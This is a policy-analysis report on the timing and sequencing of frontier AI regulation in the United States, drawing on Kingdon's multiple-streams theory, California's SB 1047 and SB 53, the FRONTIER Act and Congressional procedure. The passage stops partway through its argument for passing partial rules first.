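# Timing and sequencing of frontier AI regulation across political windows

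## Frontier AI rules, policy windows and the main hurdles in lawmaking

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Governments began writing rules for these models in earnest in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that by mid-2026 the strictest American bills had failed, while a few states had enacted more modest ones that mirrored existing company practice. Congress had passed no general law on frontier models.

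Researchers who study timing and sequencing ask how much a record like that depends on when lawmakers act and in what order. Timing means choosing when to push a bill, and sequencing means choosing which rules to pass first so as to affect what can pass later.

### The compute threshold

Training adjusts a model's internal parameters through an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and models trained with more of this computation ("compute") have tended to be more capable. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, which is much harder to do for capability. Most American frontier bills therefore use compute to define which models they cover, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

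The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required developers of any model above the threshold to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government (Federal Register, 2023). The threshold was to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set better technical conditions. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations.

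California lawmakers kept the stopgap threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, combined it with a training cost above $100 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. SB 53, the lighter law that California enacted a year later, uses the same threshold and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The European Union set the threshold for its heaviest duties ten times lower, at 10^25, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models.

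A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimated that the first model to cross 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, sixteen months after Biden's order. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold can also miss models that matter. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 instead calls for a classified benchmarking process that would identify frontier models by their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

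### Policy windows

A policy window is a short period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption. The term comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that a window opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics come together. Windows usually open because of elections, crises or new leaders, and American AI policy has recent examples of all three.

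The midterm election of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margin at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House.

A crisis, or at least a scare, opened a policy window in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. The Trump administration had opposed AI regulation until then. According to CSIS, within weeks its chief economic adviser was discussing an order under which the government would see proof of safety before a model's release. The order Trump signed in June asked companies only for voluntary cooperation, which was much less than had seemed possible in the spring.

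A new leader's arrival can open a window for repealing rules as well as enacting them. For example, Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting duties, on 20 January 2025, the day of his inauguration.

### Partial and comprehensive laws

A partial rule is a binding rule that covers one duty or one risk, such as a duty to report incidents, and leaves the rest for later. A comprehensive law is a single statute that sets duties, an enforcing body and penalties for most of the risks lawmakers want to address. These terms are imprecise because a law can be large or small along three separate dimensions, and two people who disagree about whether a bill is "comprehensive" may be judging it on different ones.

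The American frontier bills in the CSIS comparison all cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most add loss of control over the model itself. The EU's code of practice for frontier models also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

Frontier AI rules also vary in strictness. The mildest require disclosure, where a company publishes its safety plan and reports accidents. Under an audit rule, an outsider checks whether the company follows the plan. Under a licensing rule, which OpenAI openly advocated in 2023, a company needs permission before it trains or releases a model. The strictest rule is a ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes a bill of this kind from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.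 The bill would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

Finally, a law may reach many developers or only a handful. Legislators usually settle this with thresholds for compute, revenue or spending.

SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act show how much these dimensions can vary independently. Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, as Rep. Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The two measures cover a nearly identical, narrow set of risks. Both concern a single incident that kills or seriously injures about 50 people or does $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon,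 carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Both definitions exclude harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents.

Their duties differ widely. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any. Every developer above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

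The FRONTIER Act would go much further, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026):

- Any developer above 10^26 would publish a transparency report for each new model and report safety incidents.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also undergo an independent audit every year.
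- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would, on top of that, retain a government-licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time.

Although the bill covers only a narrow group of risks, it would also let the Secretary of Commerce order any of these developers to stop developing, deploying or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

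Bargaining can also narrow a bill in some respects while broadening it in others. According to a later California Assembly analysis, SB 53's backers responded to opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. These changes weakened the law's duties and left fewer companies subject to the heavier ones. But the definition of catastrophic risk became slightly broader, because its casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50 by the final text, as CSIS notes.

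### Hurdles in Congress

A president can make some rules without new legislation. The reporting duties Biden imposed rested on the Defense Production Act, an existing statute, and Trump has repeatedly used executive orders to set AI policy, including *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* in the Federal Register (2025). But the next president can revoke an order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's. Anyone who wants a federal rule to outlast an administration needs a statute, which has to get past a series of people who can each block it.

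The first hurdle is the committee chair. Every new bill normally goes to a committee with jurisdiction over its subject, and committees receive far more bills than they can work on. The chair, who always belongs to the majority party, chooses which ones get formal attention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Most of the others never advance. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September.

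If a House committee approves a bill, majority leaders decide whether it reaches the floor, where a simple majority can usually pass it. Passing a bill is harder in the Senate. The final vote there also takes a simple majority, but most questions have no time limit on debate, so a minority can block a bill by refusing to let debate end (a filibuster). Ending debate, called cloture, takes three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 of 100 senators. Supporters may need those 60 votes twice, once to take up the bill and once to bring it to a final vote, and each round can take days of floor time.

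The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, but it rarely succeeds. In practice, lawmakers have to accommodate the president's position before they send a bill.

In the Congress that convenes in January 2027, Democrats will have 56 senators, four too few to end a filibuster by themselves. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and about thirty in the House. The National Law Review's analysis of the election notes that the Trump administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates, so a standalone AI bill will need support from both parties.

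Alternatively, a frontier AI bill could be attached to a must-pass bill, one that Congress cannot easily let fail. Examples include the spending bills that keep the government running and the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. Senate amendments mostly do not have to concern the same subject as the bill, so members try to attach unrelated proposals to must-pass bills. A president who dislikes the attachment must then accept it or veto the whole bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*, reports that in December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to put three bills restricting exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment into the defence act, which has passed every year for half a century.

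Bills that take this route can still be blocked. The chip bills needed the consent of Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who was the last to give it. A year earlier, the chipmaker Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied successfully to remove a similar measure from the annual package.

The calendar is also a hurdle, because unfinished bills lapse when each two-year Congress ends, on 3 January of an odd-numbered year, and their sponsors have to start again. This makes the lame-duck session unusually important. It falls between the November election and that date, when the old Congress still sits, including members who have just lost their seats. The Congressional Research Service found in *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024* (2026) that Congress has held one after every election since 2000 and has used them to pass 49 regular spending acts, along with annual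 defence acts. The Pew Research Center counted 344 laws from the Congress of 2019–2020, of which 151, or 44 per cent, passed in its last two months.

In the December 2026 lame-duck session, after a change of control, Republicans still chair the committees and set the agenda, but everyone involved knows that this will end in January. The deadline helps some proposals but hurts others, because the incoming majority may prefer to wait for its own chairs and write a stronger text.

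### Chronology, November 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | CSIS |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with the 10^26 reporting line | Federal Register |
| June 2024 | The European Union enacts its AI Act | CSIS |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 | CSIS |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
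| July 2025 | Congress drops a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | CSIS |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | AGORA |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order on a national AI policy framework | Federal Register |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos | CSIS |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with a voluntary review of new models | Congressional Research Service |
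| 23 July 2026 | Members of both parties introduce the FRONTIER Act in the House | Rep. Obernolte's office |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections | Lau and colleagues |
| 3 December 2026 | Three chip-export bills clear the last committee objection to joining the defence act | Eastland |

### The question in dispute

Lawmakers cannot pass everything in a single policy window. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of the coming session by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists federal proposals including voluntary reporting of AI flaws, a mandatory ability to shut systems down, and the Sanders–Casar ban. Several would compete for the same committee time and the same 60 votes. The National Law Review expects targeted measures to have better odds than a comprehensive law unless a major AI incident occurs,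 but that forecast does not settle what lawmakers should pass first, if anything. A modest rule might make a stronger one easier to pass later, or it might reduce the pressure to pass one.

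## How multiple-streams theory explains the AI policy window of 2022 to 2024

The multiple-streams framework, which John Kingdon set out in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, is one of the most widely used theories of why proposals pass when they do. According to the political scientist Mucciaroni, Kingdon interviewed more than 240 people involved in federal policymaking, mostly in transport and health. In Kingdon's account, which rule passes first depends heavily on which proposals happen to be ready when an opportunity comes.

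Kingdon adapted the "garbage can" model, which three organisation theorists had developed in 1972 to describe how universities make decisions. *Travelling Far and Wide?* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) summarises its assumptions. Policymakers have very little time for each issue, and early in the process they often don't know which policy they prefer. Advocates develop ideas more or less independently of current problems, then look for a problem to attach them to.

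### The three streams

Kingdon divided this activity into three streams that run largely independently of each other.

The problem stream contains conditions that someone might persuade the government to deal with. Policymakers learn about them from indicators such as crime rates, from focusing events such as accidents, and from feedback on existing programmes. Kingdon held that a condition becomes a problem only when people see it as one. This makes "problem brokers" important. They are the scientists, journalists or officials who argue that the government should act.

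The policy stream is where specialists work out proposals. Civil servants, academics and lobbyists float ideas, criticise them and combine them, and over time a few become familiar enough to be taken seriously. Kingdon called this process "softening up". The proposals that survive it tend to meet several criteria:

- Technical feasibility: officials could actually carry the proposal out. A licensing rule for AI models, for example, needs a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones.
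- Fit with values: the proposal matches what the specialists in the field believe government should do.
- Tolerable cost: the government and the companies affected could afford it.
- Political prospects: a majority for it is at least conceivable.

The politics stream covers who holds office, what interest groups want and what Kingdon called the national mood. The mood that counts is the one politicians perceive, and they can be wrong about it. *From policy theory to application*, a draft guide to testing the framework by Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, cites a study of German labour market reforms in which key politicians misread the national mood.

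### Windows, coupling and spillover

A proposal rises on the agenda when a policy entrepreneur joins the three streams, a step Kingdon called coupling. Policy entrepreneurs spend time, money or reputation promoting a proposal, and may work inside or outside government.

Coupling is much easier while a policy window is open. A window can open in the problem stream, such as after a disaster, or in the politics stream, such as after a change of government. It cannot open in the policy stream, so supporters of even an excellent draft bill have to wait for events in the other two streams. After a disaster, policy entrepreneurs need a proposal that plausibly addresses the problem getting public attention, whereas after an election they can start from the new government's programme and find a problem to justify it.

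Some windows are predictable because elections, annual budgets and the expiry of existing laws come on known dates, while accidents and scandals open others unpredictably. Both kinds are short, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that most close before anyone has exploited them. Attention often moves to another problem before specialists can design a solution from scratch, so they need one ready beforehand. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists, among the consequences of managing an agenda badly, windows that close before solutions have enough evidence behind them.

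Kingdon also argued that success in one field can spill over into a neighbouring one. Politicians see that a formula has worked, the winning coalition is still together, and advocates can point to a precedent. His examples included deregulation, which Congress applied to airlines in 1978 and then to trucking and railways in 1980. Spillover is the part of the theory most relevant to sequencing, but it gives only limited support for beginning with a weak AI rule. The airline law was a major reform that spread to other industries, so it does not show whether a minor reform leads to a major one in the same industry.

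### From the agenda to adoption

Kingdon set out to explain agenda-setting, or how a subject gets serious attention from government. Adoption, when lawmakers pass a binding rule, is a further step, and many subjects that dominate the agenda never reach it.

Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer (2015), in *Straightening the three streams*, extended the framework to cover adoption by adding a second coupling. On this view, getting a proposal onto the agenda opens a "decision window", in which a political entrepreneur has to assemble the votes. Unlike a policy entrepreneur, a political entrepreneur must hold an elected leadership position. Political entrepreneurs can combine several measures into a package, make concessions to opponents, or present the proposal in a way that appeals to doubters.

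The two couplings require very different levels of support in the United States. Advocates can get AI onto the agenda with one influential senator or the president, but to pass a law they need every committee chair and party leader who could block it, and usually 60 senators.

A proposal can also reach the agenda without being workable. Bandau (2021) argues in *Squaring the Circle* that ideology and the pursuit of votes can get a proposal onto the agenda despite technical and legal objections, leaving policymakers with a promise they cannot easily keep.

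### What federal officials had prepared before ChatGPT

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) provides the best evidence of what was in the policy stream before ChatGPT appeared, which matters if preparation is as important as Kingdon thought. Schiff analysed 63 strategy papers, reports, budgets and other documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages in total, that the federal government had collected on its AI website. Schiff labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the events, problems, solutions and themes in them.

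Schiff then sorted most of the labels by the kind of concern behind them. "Traditional" concerns included economic growth, research and military competition, while "transformative" ones included fairness, inequality and human rights. Schiff classed privacy, safety, transparency and trust as hybrids, because officials often justified them as ways to get people to adopt AI.

Ethics appeared in 57 of the 63 documents and innovation in 59, but innovation was the most frequent theme in 40, compared with 12 for ethics and 4 for geopolitics. About 96 per cent of the focusing events officials mentioned were traditional, such as technical advances. They rarely mentioned biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests or self-driving car crashes, though the press had covered all of these widely. They also said little about the public warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

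The solutions showed the same imbalance. Just over half of those Schiff counted fell into four groups: cooperation, mostly between government and industry; research and adoption; access to data; and worker training. Officials also proposed standards, risk assessments and reporting, which could later have served as a basis for regulation. They seldom asked for public engagement, and few of their plans for it were concrete.

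Schiff drew on Kingdon's survival criteria to explain this. Officials thought engineers could fix some privacy and bias problems, so proposals on those subjects seemed feasible. Strict precautionary regulation or an attack on inequality probably went beyond what American policymakers would accept. Feasibility was a constraint even where people agreed on the aim. In 2019 the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, reported broad agreement that ethics should shape AI standards, but said it was unclear how, or whether the science was good enough yet. As a further reason, Schiff suggested that each agency interpreted ethics within its usual remit. A road safety agency, for example, is much more comfortable dealing with vehicle safety than with social inequality.

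The study is limited because Schiff did all the labelling alone and nearly all the documents came from the executive branch, so they reveal little about Congress or private lobbying. Schiff also had no separate label for catastrophic risk, the main subject of later frontier AI bills. Still, the results make it hard to conclude that federal officials had a worked-out regulatory proposal waiting for a political opening.

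### How ChatGPT opened a window

*Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing in the Policy Process?* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) treats the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event. This stretches the term, which usually means a sudden, harmful event such as a flood or a plane crash. The launch did little visible harm. Its main political effect was that millions of people, including politicians, could suddenly see what the technology did.

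Hemesath and Wenzelburger's *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (2026) offers an explanation that fits better, although its examples are genetically modified crops, nanotechnology and COVID-19. It argues that Kingdon had in mind situations where policymakers have too much information and too many ways to interpret it. Policymakers facing a new phenomenon may have hardly any information. A trusted expert can then open a policy window by convincing people that the uncertainty is itself dangerous and that waiting is riskier than acting.

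In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Few of them could point to harm that had already occurred, but their reputations made the warning hard to dismiss.

The effect was international. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) found that the British government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis. *Governance fix?* (Ulnicane, 2024) examined the first international initiatives on generative AI, from the G7, the OECD and Britain's AI Safety Summit.

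The problem stream was therefore ready by the spring of 2023, at least in the sense that politicians agreed something needed attention, but they disagreed about what. Extinction, copyright, elections, jobs, discrimination and competition with China each had advocates, and each problem suggested a different law.

### The Senate hearings and forums

On 16 May 2023 the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on rules for AI. Senators and witnesses discussed new federal regulators, compulsory audits and licences that companies would need before releasing a model, according to *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the senators to regulate. Between September and December, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, hosted nine closed forums with executives, researchers, unions and civil rights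 groups. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues from both parties published a roadmap that left the committees to write the bills.

AI was plainly on the agenda, and Schumer, its political entrepreneur, had more control over the Senate floor than anyone else. But the policy stream was not ready. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five prominent American proposals from 2023 and 2024, from industry, campaign groups, academics, federal lawmakers and California. Most relied on skilled staff and formal processes for managing AI. They did not agree on which techniques would reduce the risks most effectively, a question close to what Kingdon meant by technical feasibility. Their writers also rarely discussed which measures should come first.

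The politics stream was only partly ready. Democrats held 51 Senate seats, nine short of what they needed to end a filibuster, and Republicans controlled the House. Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law. R Street points out that even lawmakers who all wanted one disagreed over liability and how far it should override state laws, and that AI legislation raises the same disputes. The second coupling never really began, because no bill to regulate frontier models reached a floor vote. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht has since argued that safety advocates used this window badly.

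The mood then changed. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, the main theme was beating China, and Altman said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Trump's election may not fully explain this change. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, a critical account of the industry, traces early signs of it to the end of Biden's term, when officials increasingly described the government's main job as helping the AI industry.

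Altman's change of position also raises a problem for the theory. Kingdon assumed that different people mostly run the different streams, but in 2023 the same companies built the technology, warned about it and proposed the remedy. *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026) uses the term "super policy entrepreneurs" for firms that are active in every stream and at every stage. When such firms lose interest in a proposal, it can lose its technical advice and political support at once.

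### Biden's executive order

Biden's executive order of October 2023 avoided the second coupling almost entirely, because the president could act without assembling a majority. The order needed only a ready problem stream and favourable politics inside one administration.

The policy stream was ready only for modest measures. Biden set up reporting duties with a stopgap compute threshold, but no licensing system. Hemesath and Wenzelburger call this kind of measure an "ad-hoc solution", a temporary rule of thumb that policymakers adopt because no fully developed proposal exists. They expect such solutions to lean towards precaution, such as restricting a technology until someone shows it is safe, but Biden's reporting duties were much milder.

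The revocation in January 2025 came from the politics stream alone, since no new evidence about AI risk prompted it. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal the order, so the proposal was ready when the election opened a window, and Trump could carry it out without anyone else's vote. According to R Street, the new administration justified the change as a way to strengthen American dominance in AI.

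### The AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the British summit in November 2023. The American institute was part of NIST, and its main jobs were to test models and develop guidance on risk.

Conditions in all three streams favored a model-testing institute at NIST. Testing was feasible, cost little, and fitted NIST's traditional role as a source of technical standards. It made sense even to people who disagreed about how dangerous the models were. Companies had little reason to object, because the institute could not order them to do anything.

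The streams had not converged on creating a regulator. The 2023–2024 Congress ended without settling what R Street recalls as a heated debate over which regulatory powers, if any, the institute should have. The institute outlived the order, but the Trump administration later converted it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a mission more focused on promoting the industry. R Street's analyst thought the conversion might make it easier for Congress to endorse the body in law, since it no longer looked like the beginning of a regulator.

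### SB 1047

California came closest to adopting a binding law on frontier models during this window. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* (He, 2024) reported that the bill would require developers to make sure their models could not cause serious public harms, such as cyberattacks or the creation of a chemical weapon. The models the bill covered did not exist yet.

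Wiener was both a policy entrepreneur and a political entrepreneur. Passing a bill was also much easier in Sacramento than in Washington, since Democrats held the governorship and large majorities in both chambers, and a minority could not filibuster. Wiener used the tools that Herweg and colleagues describe. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* combined safety duties with a provision meant to give academic researchers and startups access to computing power, which gave two groups of likely critics a reason to support it. In August Wiener made concessions, dropping a proposed state regulator and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before harm had occurred. Both chambers had passed the bill by the end of the month.

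The concessions did not win over the main business lobby. CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) complains that the bill was a "moving target" and that it would have made developers guarantee that their models would never cause certain harms. The second complaint overstates the final text, which required developers to take reasonable care. But the first shows a drawback of bargaining late, since each amendment meant to reassure opponents also gave them something new to analyse and object to.

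By September the bill had started a national argument, which included whether a state should regulate this technology at all. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) described that argument before the governor's decision. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom's stated objection to the bill was that it used size and cost as a guide to danger. This is an objection about technical feasibility, which suggests that the policy stream was not ready. But the political stream may have been the obstacle, since the governor faced strong pressure from a major home industry and some of the most powerful people in his party. The two explanations are hard to separate because politicians who veto bills for political reasons usually give technical ones.

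ECIPE (2024), a Brussels think tank, suggests that the consequences of doing nothing also mattered. California faced no immediate consequences, but the EU, which enacted its AI Act that year, had to worry that without a common law its member states would pass conflicting laws and break up the single market.

After the veto, the issue returned to the policy stream. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), Newsom convened a working group of experts on frontier models. In Kingdon's terms, this was a new round of softening up before the lighter SB 53 followed.

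### Two rival theories

In 1959, the economist and political scientist Charles Lindblom gave a different account of policy change, now called incrementalism. He argued that officials cannot compare every possible policy, so they compare a few that differ slightly from what they already do, choose one, and correct it after seeing the results. Incrementalism implies that small AI rules will come first and that anything comprehensive will build up gradually from them. Policy windows matter less under this theory, since a missed step can usually be taken later.

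Much of the federal record fits incrementalism. Biden relied on an old statute, and the safety institute was an addition to an existing agency. R Street recommends continuing this approach, arguing that a bill covering every AI problem would be too broad to succeed. Incrementalism is much worse at explaining the sudden rush of activity in 2023, or why a president could remove the main federal rules on his first day back in office.

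Punctuated equilibrium theory, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed in 1993, starts from the same observation about limited attention but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Policymakers cannot consider all issues at once, so they ignore most of them, and policy on those issues barely changes. When attention shifts, change can be rapid and profound, and according to *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on the theory, it can set a new direction for policy after decades of small adjustments. Under the theory, another long period of little change follows a large reform, so a weak rule passed during such a reform period could remain in place for a generation.

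Attention to AI rose abruptly after ChatGPT, but federal law did not change abruptly. Baumgartner and Jones would explain this by arguing that institutions with many hurdles resist change for longer and then change more sharply. If they are right, 2022 to 2024 may have been the start of a longer upheaval. This is harder to accept because their theory does not indicate how long to wait before concluding that no upheaval is coming.

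Kingdon's position lies between these rival views. He thought that agendas can change suddenly, while the proposals in the policy stream develop gradually. This describes 2023 quite well. Attention to AI grew within months, but specialists were still arguing about how to measure how dangerous a model is when the window began to close.

### Whether the theory can be tested

The main objection to multiple-streams theory is that analysts usually identify windows after the fact. If a bill passes, they conclude that a window was open and the streams came together. If it fails, they find a stream that wasn't ready. Cairney and Zahariadis have described the criticism that the window works as a "deus ex machina", a device brought in at the end to explain whatever happened. For example, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but if he had signed it, an analyst could have used the same bill, lobbying and legislative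 votes to show that all three streams were ready.

Loose use of the theory has made this worse. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, a 2024 Cambridge volume, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or standard summaries of the framework. Only 334 stated in their abstracts that they applied, tested or examined it. An earlier review had found that researchers used Kingdon's terms but defined them differently. The volume is meant to fix this with common hypotheses and advice on how to measure each part of the framework.

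Herweg and colleagues' draft guide gives specific tests:

- The problem stream is ready if an indicator, event or piece of feedback has drawn policymakers' attention and a problem broker has persuaded them that it is a problem.
- The policy stream is ready if at least one proposal meets the survival criteria.
- The politics stream is ready for agenda change if a key policymaker is actively trying to build a majority.
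- A problem window is open if policymakers also consider the issue important, most clearly because they believe it threatens their re-election.

The guide also recommends looking for windows that opened but led to nothing, because researchers can learn little from successes alone.

Few members of Congress in 2023 can have believed that AI would cost them their seats, and it was a minor issue in the 2024 campaign. By the re-election test, then, ChatGPT brought AI a great deal of attention but did not open much of a problem window, which would help explain why many hearings produced little law. A researcher could have checked this with polls and interviews in 2023, before knowing the outcome.

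Hemesath and Wenzelburger's revision makes the theory harder to test in one respect. In the standard theory, a proposal that fails the survival criteria is unlikely to reach the agenda. Hemesath and Wenzelburger add an exception for ad-hoc solutions under high uncertainty, so both well-prepared and badly prepared proposals can now succeed. The exception is useful only if researchers measure uncertainty separately, which they suggest doing through expert disagreement, missing data and the newness of the phenomenon. They acknowledge that their hypotheses still need empirical testing.

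They expect that as evidence about a new technology accumulates, rival camps will form around competing interpretations, and far-reaching proposals will become less viable than small ones. Advocates of broad rules would then have their best chance early, when little is known. The American record supports only half of this. A narrower proposal for frontier AI did succeed later, in California in 2025, but broad ones failed in 2023 and 2024, when the uncertainty was greatest.

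## The case for passing partial rules first

Many supporters of frontier AI rules draw a practical conclusion from the failure of the broad bills: pass the small rules that can pass now, and use them to prepare for larger ones. Their argument has four premises:

1. Only partial rules can pass in most policy windows.
2. Disclosure and incident reports produce the evidence that stronger rules need.
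3. Early rules build up agencies, auditors and supporters.
4. Mistakes in a small law cost less to correct.

People with very different views of AI have accepted some version of this argument. A few weeks after the SB 1047 veto, a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who disagreed about AI jointly proposed transparency measures in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) called disclosure "a practical first step" while experts work out safety standards.

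### The California expert report

The fullest source for the argument is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after the veto. Its guiding principle is "trust but verify", meaning that governments should use what developers know about their own models, but outsiders should be able to check developers' claims. The report recommends published safety information, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It takes no position on any bill and presents these measures as a package, so it supports starting with information more clearly than it supports a strict sequence.

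Three historical cases support the recommendations. The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community, and its security weaknesses persisted as it grew. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count connected machines, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them. Policymakers still responded to individual incidents and left the underlying design alone. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the dangers of smoking while the companies publicly emphasised doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming quite accurately while the company called such projections speculative.

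These cases are good evidence for acting early and for checking what companies say, but weaker evidence for acting in small steps. The first federal tobacco rule, in 1966, was a partial disclosure rule, and it helped to block stronger regulation. It required a single line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous". According to Bommasani and colleagues, the companies lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning, and weak federal regulation then overrode tougher state efforts.

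### Only partial rules can pass in most windows

The best support for this premise comes from state legislation. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and CSIS found no such duty in the later bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. Legislators also removed mandatory outside audits from both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before they became law. Illinois kept the audits in its 2026 law, so stricter rules may already be getting easier to pass.

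In Congress, broad bills face procedural problems as well as opposition. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. They split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that disclosure and outside auditing had support from both large developers and safety advocates, and could move quickly. In the announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said Congress needed a bill "that can actually pass" but called it "only the first step".

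In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin suggests that partial measures such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting might win veto-proof majorities in the next Congress. Wiblin expects the list of passable measures to grow, but thinks they will not be enough without a much bigger change in policy.

Even a small bill can stall. Eleven pieces of the Obernolte–Trahan package cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The premise behind passing partial rules first also applies to most windows, not all. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recommends making whatever progress politics allows while drafting stronger rules for when governments are more interested.

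### Disclosure produces the evidence for stronger rules

Lawmakers may write useless rules if they act on thin evidence, but waiting for better evidence may mean acting too late. Advocates of partial rules propose to avoid this dilemma by first passing a law that produces evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that waiting for stronger evidence before requiring transparency is self-defeating, because it makes that evidence harder to get.

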